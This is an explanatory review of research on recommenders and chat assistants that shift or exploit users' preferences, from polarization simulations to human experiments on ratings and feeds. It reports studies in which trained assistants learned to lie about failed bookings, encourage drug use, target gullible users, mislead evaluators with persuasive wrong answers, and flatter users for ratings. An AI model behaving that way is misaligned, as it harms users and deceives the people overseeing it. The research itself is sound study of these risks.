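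There are five types of user, who differ in how likely they are to click on each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Recommendations change these users by a single rule. Seeing a right-wing item multiplies a left-wing user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than one. Right-wing users react to left-wing items the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 75%, since users who clicked on everything from their own side would be unrealistic. The rule simplifies findings that people who see a lot of content from the opposing side can become more attached to their own.

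A strong-left user who sees only left-wing items clicks on 12 of the 30 on average. Suppose ten right-wing items are enough to raise this user's probability of clicking on a left-wing item to the cap. Those ten get about one click, and the 20 left-wing items that follow get 15, for a total of about 16. So a recommender can get more clicks by first showing users things they don't like.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing items, which revealed which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The polarizing rule doesn't apply to centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them centrist items. It also used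 the three phases on types of user that were not in its training, such as one who clicked on 50% of left-wing items and 5% of everything else.

The recommender had no explicit model of people. It kept only six counts, recording how often it had recommended each source and how often the user had clicked on it. These counts did not represent users' opinions or the fact that recommendations can change them. But over many sessions, showing right-wing items to apparently left-wing users tended to lead to more clicks later, so the recommender raised its estimate of that action's value. A system can therefore learn to manipulate people by trial and error, without representing what it is doing to them.

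Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this recommender with a much simpler one, which chooses at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate so far. The simpler one earned a similar number of clicks. They conclude that policies without deliberate tampering can do about as well, and find it worrying that Q-learning produced a tampering policy every time they retrained the recommender. But about a third of the simpler recommender's random choices also come from the opposing side, so it polarizes partisan users by accident. The comparison suggests that deliberate tampering gained little over random exploration, but it doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would earn if it left users' opinions alone.

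### Drift without an incentive

Simulated users can also drift towards extremes even when the recommender has nothing to gain from it. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), then at DeepMind, represent a user's interest in each item as a number that can rise or fall without limit. They call the user's interests "degenerate" if those interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started.

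They prove that this happens under fairly weak conditions to an item that the user keeps seeing. Above some level of interest, seeing the item must always have some chance of raising interest further, and below that level, some chance of lowering it. Interest will then swing arbitrarily far, though it may come back in between. It moves away for good if, in addition, each step is limited in size and interest at the extremes moves outward by at least some fixed amount on average. Neither result depends on the recommender's goal.

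In the main simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user sees five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For some items, clicking increases the user's interest and passing over the item reduces it, so existing likes and dislikes grow stronger. The simulation compares five recommenders. One picks items at random, and two learn from clicks while still trying unfamiliar items. A fourth is given the user's exact interests and shows the items they currently like most. The fifth is told which items reinforce themselves fastest and shows those.

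Users' interests drifted under all five recommenders. Even random recommendations, which serve no objective, caused some drift, though it was the slowest. The recommender that always showed the fastest-reinforcing items caused the fastest drift by far and also maximized clicks in the long run. So in this model the feedback loop changes interests whatever the recommender's objective is, but an objective that counts long-run clicks favours the policy that changes them fastest.

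Some random exploration helped limit the drift. But adding a little randomness to the recommender that showed current favourites sped up the drift at first, because it led to items that reinforced themselves faster. A steady supply of new items helped more, since it let a recommender limit how often the user saw any one of them. With enough new items, the random recommender and the two that learned from clicks stopped causing drift, but the other two still caused it.

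Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticize this model for treating items as unrelated, since real recommenders use a user's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. Their own model, developed at Facebook, makes such predictions. Each item has a fixed set of features, and the system keeps a weight for how much the user likes each feature. An item's score is the sum of its weighted features. The system predicts that the user will probably like the item if the score is positive and probably won't if it is negative.

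The main assumption is that the user is slightly more likely to like the item than the system predicts when the score is positive, and slightly less likely when it is negative. In its summary of the work, Facebook describes this as a slight inclination of users to reinforce their own opinions.

This is enough to start a loop. Suppose the system predicts that a user will like 60% of cycling videos, and the user likes 63%. The system raises its weights to predict 63%, but by then the user likes slightly more than that. The same happens in reverse with videos the user tends to dislike. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, on average, each correction increases the overall size of the weights if the system starts with some estimate of the user's tastes and the items vary along every dimension the weights can represent. The weights stay constant only if they are all zero, and any departure from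 zero grows.

The proof doesn't establish how fast the weights grow. In simulations, the predicted probability of liking an item moved towards one or zero, and recommendations narrowed to items like those the user had favoured at the start. Some simulations took users' starting tastes from real film and song ratings, but they still used the assumed rule for how tastes change.

The result therefore depends on users always being a little more extreme than predicted. If the predictions were exactly right, the average correction would be zero. If users grew tired of familiar things and liked them less than predicted, the same formula would shrink the weights, at least when corrections are small. Both kinds of user are easy to imagine, and we can't work out from the mathematics which is more common.

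Kalimeris and colleagues also report a three-week experiment on Facebook, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. They ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had been seeing a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos and interacted with content up to 2% more. This is evidence that a platform can reduce exposure without losing engagement. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, so it doesn't test the assumption about drift.

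### How much depends on the simulated user

The users in all these models change when they see recommendations because the researchers wrote them that way. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm will exploit changeable users, but it provides no evidence about how changeable real people are.

The models also make different assumptions about how people change. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, seeing a topic makes users more interested in it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes partisans keener on their own side's. To make a left-wing user more left-wing, a recommender would show left-wing articles under the first rule and right-wing articles under the second. The algorithm learned the three-phase strategy under one particular rule, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their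 simulation shows little about what tampering would look like in practice. They call for simulated users with more complex preferences that also change for outside reasons, and for tests with deep Q-learning, which is closer to what industry uses.

The outcome also depends on whether simulated users have tastes of their own. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), simulated users choose among recommended items according to how much they value each one, and fewer users value more extreme topics. These users rarely choose extreme content when the system offers it, whereas users who blindly followed recommendations would end up consuming it.

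*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) still uses hand-written rules in its simulation of 100 users, whose opinions respond to a recommender that shows them matching content. More varied recommendations weaken the reinforcement but reduce engagement. Users in the model engage only with content that matches their opinions, so the drop in engagement follows from that assumption.

### Users estimated from people or played by language models

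One alternative is to build the simulation from measurements of how people behave. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) first had participants choose from ranked lists of news articles. Participants favoured articles near the top and articles that matched their politics, and those with more extreme views more often "highlighted" an article after clicking on it, which is similar to liking or sharing a post.

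D'Ignazi and colleagues then simulated users with these habits. In the most engagement-driven version, a highlighted click counted 101 times as much towards an article's popularity as a plain click, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each had their own ranking. Articles that extreme users highlighted rose to the top, and more moderate users on the same side then clicked on them because they were ranked high. Clicks became more extreme and more polarized, and a second experiment with people supported this prediction.

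However, each simulated user's political position is fixed, so their clicks become more extreme only because the list in front of them changes. D'Ignazi and colleagues therefore claim an effect only on what people consume, not on their attitudes. A platform's click records could show the same pattern without any change in what its users want.

Other recent simulations use language models to play the users. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user an opinion and a degree of stubbornness, described in words. A language model writes the users' posts and determines how each reader's opinion changes. Tone can therefore affect opinions, whereas the simple numerical models used for comparison can't distinguish a neutral message from an aggressive one with the same stance.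 On average, opinions were more spread out and more extreme with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 on measures where the maximum is 1. The recommender followed fixed rules, such as connecting users with many contacts in common, and had no engagement score to maximize.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate about 5,000 buyers of office products and 19,000 buyers of toys, based on real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every user five products, the user picked one, and the recommender was retrained on the choices. The recommenders were trained only to predict the next choice, so they weren't rewarded for influencing users. Even so, the range of product categories that users saw usually narrowed, and with all four recommenders tested, a small set of popular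 products took up a growing share of the recommendations.

These users must pick one of the five products even if they dislike them all, so their choices keep the feedback loop going when a real shopper could leave. Yang and colleagues also didn't check their simulated users' behaviour against that of real users, and they ran each setup only once. They advise using the results to compare recommenders, and warn against using them to estimate how much real recommendations narrow.

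None of these newer simulations trains a recommender to maximize long-run engagement, so they don't repeat Kasirzadeh and Evans's test with more realistic users. But if a language model played the users in such a test, the recommender would learn to do whatever changes the model's answers, and the same things might have little effect on people.

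## What language models learn when trained on approval that can be gamed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the user of a chat assistant and trained the assistant to win that user's approval. The assistant learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and play down risks, because those replies earned higher ratings. In most of these cases, it got the higher ratings without changing what the user wanted.

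### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Companies are tempted to train models on users' ratings instead of paid annotators' judgments, because the ratings are free, plentiful and closely tied to whether customers come back.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to thousands of simulated users. Another language model took each user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant towards the first group and away from the second, then began the next round with the updated assistant. They stopped when ratings levelled off. About 128,000 different conversation openings, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept the assistant from memorizing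 good replies.

The assistant was never told to manipulate anyone in this procedure. It could find better-rated replies only through random variation in what it wrote, and the best-rated replies often went against its safety training. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued.

The four settings differ in what the assistant has to do to earn a better rating:

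| Setting | What the assistant learns to do | What this changes in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips | Only the rating |
| Political questions: the user's wording hints at their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views | Only the rating |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the error, or suggest not booking | A belief, or the choice to book |
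| Advice on actions: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The choice, and through it later ratings |

In therapy talk and political questions, the assistant only agrees with a desire or opinion the user already has. The conversation ends after one reply, so the simulation has no later state of mind to measure. A real person might well become more committed after such a reply, but this experiment can't test that.

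In the booking setting, the user doesn't see the tool's error message. Users tend to give bad ratings when they hear about the error, so the assistant learns to tell them that the booking succeeded. The user believes this and thinks well of the service. Sometimes the assistant instead tries to make the user doubt the plan, for instance by asking whether they really want to visit New York in this weather. If that works, the assistant has changed the user's decision.

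Advice on actions comes closest to the theory of influence. In one conversation, an organ-transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents rejection. The trained assistant suggests taking a little break. The patient skips the dose, feels wonderful and is pleased with the assistant's next message too. By changing the patient's choice in the first step, the assistant therefore gets a higher rating in the second. Training greatly increased how often users took the harmful action. However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each user was to act on the advice. The researchers also wrote the pleasant experience into the simulation, which they admit is unrealistic.

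### Gaming a rating and changing a preference

Williams and colleagues call the behavior they observed "feedback gaming", because the assistant exploits a flaw in how users give ratings without changing how users judge. They considered "feedback tampering", a term from earlier work on reward tampering, but decided that it fits deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing someone's preferences or values.

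One way to tell deceiving a user from changing what the user wants is to imagine that the user learns all the facts. A traveller who arrives to find no hotel room will want to take back the thumbs up, because the traveller wanted a room all along and the assistant only hid the fact that there wasn't one. If the assistant had instead made the traveller stop caring about the trip, the traveller would still stand by the good rating after learning there was no room.

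Therapy talk is harder to classify. A gambler who asks for permission to buy more lottery tickets may rate encouragement highly, knowing all the facts, and regret it the next morning. The assistant has encouraged one of two desires that were already in conflict, and the gambler gave the rating while that desire was stronger. The assistant hasn't deceived the gambler or created a new desire.

Whether deceiving or flattering people counts as changing their preferences also depends on the formal model one uses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics of changing reward functions could describe their cases too. Carroll and colleagues' notion of a cognitive state, for example, is broad enough that it would count the deceived traveller as influenced. But a result about false beliefs or flattery is still weak evidence for the narrower claim that training on approval produces assistants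 that change what people want.

### Picking out the users who can be gamed

Most people in therapy probably wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others didn't. The assistant could see notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

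When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users but behaved well with the rest. One example uses two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has shouted at his staff and his wife. The notes on the two differ only in character traits. The assistant praises the independent Mateo for facing up to his anger and offers to explore its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff are incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

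The objective rewards treating the two groups differently, since an assistant that treats everybody alike loses ratings with one group or the other. This is also why a small minority can matter. Two percent of a million users is 20,000 people, and a post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text.

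A label such as "gullible" makes the task easy, so Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- When the only clue was a favourite colour (red for gameable users and blue for the others), the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.
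- When it had no notes and only subtle differences in the user's message, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed after two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to work out the difference during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The colour experiment suggests that the assistant doesn't need to understand what makes a person vulnerable, and that any feature that correlates with the right ratings is enough. Similarly, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could polarize users while keeping only six counts. But half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so the results don't show that faint clues are enough when only 2% of users are gameable.

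### Why the obvious remedies disappointed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This helped little, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned the behaviour. In their post, the researchers attribute this to slightly indulgent replies, which were mild enough to pass the filter and earned better ratings than firm ones. The assistant became more indulgent than any example it had trained on. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost all of its therapy conversations.

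In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant began talking users out of booking instead, and the judge missed this. One user was considering a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the assistant didn't mention the failure. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. Users would eventually have discovered that a booking didn't exist, but they may never notice that they were steered away from making one.

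Standard tests didn't reliably reveal any of this. One of them measures sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, by checking how far its answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how often it produces toxic text. Lower scores are better on both:

| Assistant | Sycophancy on quiz questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
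| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| After therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| After therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| After therapy talk with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The assistant that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model, presumably because nothing in the tests marks the user as gameable. The assistant trained with safety examples scored best, so a developer who relied on these tests would have picked it as the safest, even though it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

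Williams and colleagues also asked trained assistants to write out their reasoning before replying. Some of it was openly strategic, such as a plan to validate a user's beliefs so that he would keep coming back. Far more often, the assistant argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. So we can't tell from it whether the assistant was trying to exploit anyone.

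### Wrong answers that convince real people

Williams and colleagues used no human raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people who are trying to judge them correctly.

The study used two tasks whose correct answers could be checked independently of the evaluators. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments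 and didn't know whether the output came from a model before or after the feedback training.

Having people rate every answer during training would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule to imitate the evaluators, who typically tried two or three simple tests, and its results matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

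| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became more convincing but hardly more correct. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They hadn't become lazier, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on simple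 tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

All of this concerns people's beliefs about whether an answer is right. The evaluators wanted correct answers before and after the training, and the model got better at seeming to provide them. This is a clear case of feedback gaming without preference change.

Researchers dispute how far the result applies to ordinary feedback training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they regard as major bugs. In the reading task, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The model being trained was given only the opening of the passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in nearly 90% of cases. Because it mostly couldn't learn to answer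 correctly, the main thing it could learn was to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer model and revised instructions. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70%, and they no longer saw the reward rising while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall. They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found milder problems in the programming task, where the model saw a cut-off description about a third of the time, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

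Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that real reviewers often can't check a long document either, and that the experiment never explicitly rewarded deception. Both sides can be right. The experiment shows what happens when a judge can't check the answer and the model usually can't find it. The rerun suggests that when both have the information they need, giving the right answer is the easier way to earn the reward. Wen and colleagues' own control run is consistent with this. When they rewarded correctness, the model improved at the task and its mistakes misled people far less often.

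### Simulated ratings, short conversations and small models

Williams and colleagues had cited Wen's study as evidence from real people that supported their own simulated results, so the dispute affects their case too. Carroll co-wrote both the simulated study and the critique. The critique is only about whether Wen's experiment shows how much models mislead people after ordinary training on annotators' judgments. It does not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

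Williams and colleagues defend their use of simulated users by saying that testing such assistants on real people would be costly and, in settings like therapy talk, possibly unethical. They also argue that the simulated users needn't be typical, because a model can learn through training to identify even a small minority who rate harmful replies highly. That is a good answer to the complaint that most users aren't so gullible, but it doesn't address the possibility that real vulnerable users rate erratically or seldom rate at all, which would make the pattern much harder to learn. The researchers say they set out to show that this behaviour can emerge, and they don't estimate how common it is.

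In theory, longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible, but these experiments barely test that. The main conversations last one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but found the training unstable and saw no significant increase in harm. They blame their training method and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. So far, the experiments provide evidence about quick ways of winning approval, but little about slow changes in taste.

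Harmful behaviour also increased when the training was repeated on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. All of these models were small even by 2024 standards. Larger models may have more robust safety training, but they may also be better at noticing which users will reward which behaviour. The Gemma results don't show which effect matters more.

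### Newer models and real users' reactions

Later work has studied related behaviour in more models, but mostly agreement with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. Across 11 models, they did so 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of cases, they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The human preference datasets that developers use for training also rewarded this behaviour, so annotators' approval may be one of its causes.

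A model can learn to agree too readily even without human raters. Developers increasingly use another model as the judge and give it written criteria. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), reinforcement learning amplified agreement when those criteria expressed supportiveness or courtesy through validation, deference and avoiding conflict. The paper doesn't claim that all kindly worded criteria have this effect, but it shows that a developer can accidentally write a bias toward agreement into the judge's criteria before any user has rated anything.

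Evidence from real users' ratings is scarcer, and the most direct comes from two reports by companies on their own systems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained an assistant on that prediction along with measures of helpfulness and safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. They also encountered reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, and had to balance the objectives carefully. The increase in Love reactions could come from better answers, more ingratiating ones, or both, and it does not show whether users' preferences changed.

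*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports that users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore learns to favour flattery, which the paper likens to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tend to give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so the model favours long answers over useful questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

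These flaws are much more mundane than the ones in the simulations. A model that says "have a good night" to score well is exploiting people's habit of pressing a feedback button at certain times. It isn't targeting anyone vulnerable, and it needn't affect the user at all. The developers could also see the problem and respond, which would be harder with an assistant that misbehaved with only 2% of its users.

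## Experiments on whether recommendations and feeds change people

Simulations of what a system would do to people have to assume how easily they change. To measure that, researchers have randomly assigned real users to different recommendations and compared what they said and did afterwards. The earliest experiments were about film ratings, and most of the recent ones are about politics.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

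Some sites display a predicted rating next to each item, which estimates how much the user will like it. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether these predictions affect the ratings that users then give. They asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, to re-rate films they had rated before. When the site showed no prediction, the new ratings were very consistent with the earlier ones. When it showed a false prediction, one point above or below the earlier rating, the new ratings tended to move towards it. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release about the study, adds that false predictions could turn a negative rating into a positive one. Users also became dissatisfied with systems that made inaccurate predictions.

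These users were trying to remember how much they had liked a film, and an uncertain memory is easy to sway. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed the need to remember. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and immediately rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, some before the episode and some after. The researchers told some of those who saw it before the episode that the system was in an early stage of development.

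| Prediction | Mean rating if it was 1.5 | Mean rating if it was 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Shown after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Shown before, from an "early stage" system | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, so people apparently discounted predictions they had reason to doubt.

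The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. If it worked by changing how they experienced the show, it should have had a larger effect beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it probably acts when people are deciding what rating to give. That means it changes a judgment, or perhaps only the reported rating, rather than what someone wants from a comedy. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 journal version of this work, describes the prediction as an anchor for a "constructed preference". On this view, people asked for a rating form an opinion of the show on the spot, using whatever information is available, rather than recalling one they already had.

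Two further experiments used a working recommender system. In one, 197 people watched a show they hadn't seen, and for some of them the researchers raised or lowered the system's real prediction of their rating by 1.5 stars. Ratings averaged about half a star higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. Showing an accurate prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In the other experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star the researchers shifted the prediction.

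*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a later review, describes experiments in which the effect persisted when people named the price they would pay for a song. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised that price by almost 20%, even when people had to listen to a sample first. The review notes that little research has tested whether such effects last even a day. When people saw a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings, their later judgments showed no measurable bias. Video and news feeds usually don't display predicted ratings, so the anchoring experiments provide little evidence about how those feeds affect people.

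### How biased ratings get back into the system

The experiments do show that a recommender's predictions can influence the ratings it learns from, which Adomavicius and colleagues call "preference pollution". This is a problem because developers treat a rating given after watching as the truth about what the user likes, and use it to check the system's predictions and train the next version.

Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars, the site predicts four, and ratings always move 35% of the way towards the prediction. The viewer gives 3.35 stars. The system's measured error is then 0.65 stars instead of one, although its prediction was no better. If the next version learns from the 3.35, it will also predict too high a rating for people with similar tastes.

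This error would shrink if each version predicted the last rating it received from such viewers. The predictions would go from 4 to 3.35, 3.12 and 3.04, gradually approaching the right answer. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model of preference amplification, the amplification keeps growing because users always go a little further than the system predicts, whereas the ratings in this example move only part of the way toward the prediction. So in this simple case anchoring only delays the correction, which fits the warning in the MovieLens study's press release that recommenders would take longer than expected to recover from fake ratings. Correction is harder in a real system because each person usually rates a film once and the false ratings also affect predictions for other films and other people.

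By the same arithmetic, the best prediction depends on the system's objective. A system rewarded for accurate predictions does best by predicting three stars, which gives it zero error, while one rewarded for high ratings does best by predicting five stars for everything, which gets it 3.7 from this viewer. Inflating predictions might stop working once users noticed, as the results for the "early stage" system suggest. A system that optimizes over a long enough period might then make honest predictions, much as it would avoid clickbait.

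Removing bias from ratings after they have been collected is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased and found this "very problematic", probably because the bias varies so much between users and items. It recommends avoiding the bias when collecting ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues report a test of seven ways to display predictions. Graphical displays reduced the bias, but none of the seven eliminated it.

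### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

To study social media feeds, researchers change the posts that people see, usually for days or weeks, and then ask them about politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, they replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. This substantially changed the political content users saw, and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. In other experiments in the series, researchers reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experiments also found no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

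In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that a feed algorithm could have a lasting effect on political views that doesn't go away when researchers switch it off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off could miss that effect, so they also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the study could compare users who switched to it, users who switched away from it, and users whose feed stayed the same.

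The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people in the study differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
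| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the last, while none of the effects of switching off are significant. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effects.

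The algorithm probably has this effect by changing whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and conservatives, and far fewer by news organizations, than the chronological feed did. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Posts from these accounts would still appear if people switched back to the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off likewise kept the accounts they already followed, so some of its influence remained in their feeds.

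However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they can't rule out that differences in personality explain it. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Most of these outcomes are opinions about public affairs. Following an account is closer to the kind of preference a recommender serves, because it is a choice about what to see in future. But the algorithm may only have shown people accounts that already suited their tastes, as with the new YouTube channels in the Effective Altruism Forum post.

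### Steering what people watch

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, studied choices between videos. They built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants saw an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four real YouTube recommendations. In the "slanted" version, three of the four took the same side as the video the person had just watched, compared with two in the "balanced" version. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it.

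Slanted recommendations barely affected opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative, both in the same experiment. The studies were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. They also detected an effect of the first video on moderates, which suggests that the method could detect persuasion.

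People's viewing choices changed more. With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Liu and colleagues calculate that people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the lists contained more videos from one side. So a recommender can change what people watch by changing what is available, without changing their tastes. To find out whether tastes changed too, the researchers would have had to offer everyone the same choices afterwards, which they did not do.

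The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a recommender leads people to increasingly extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about the same. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues stress that their experiments don't rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

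### Reordering posts about political opponents

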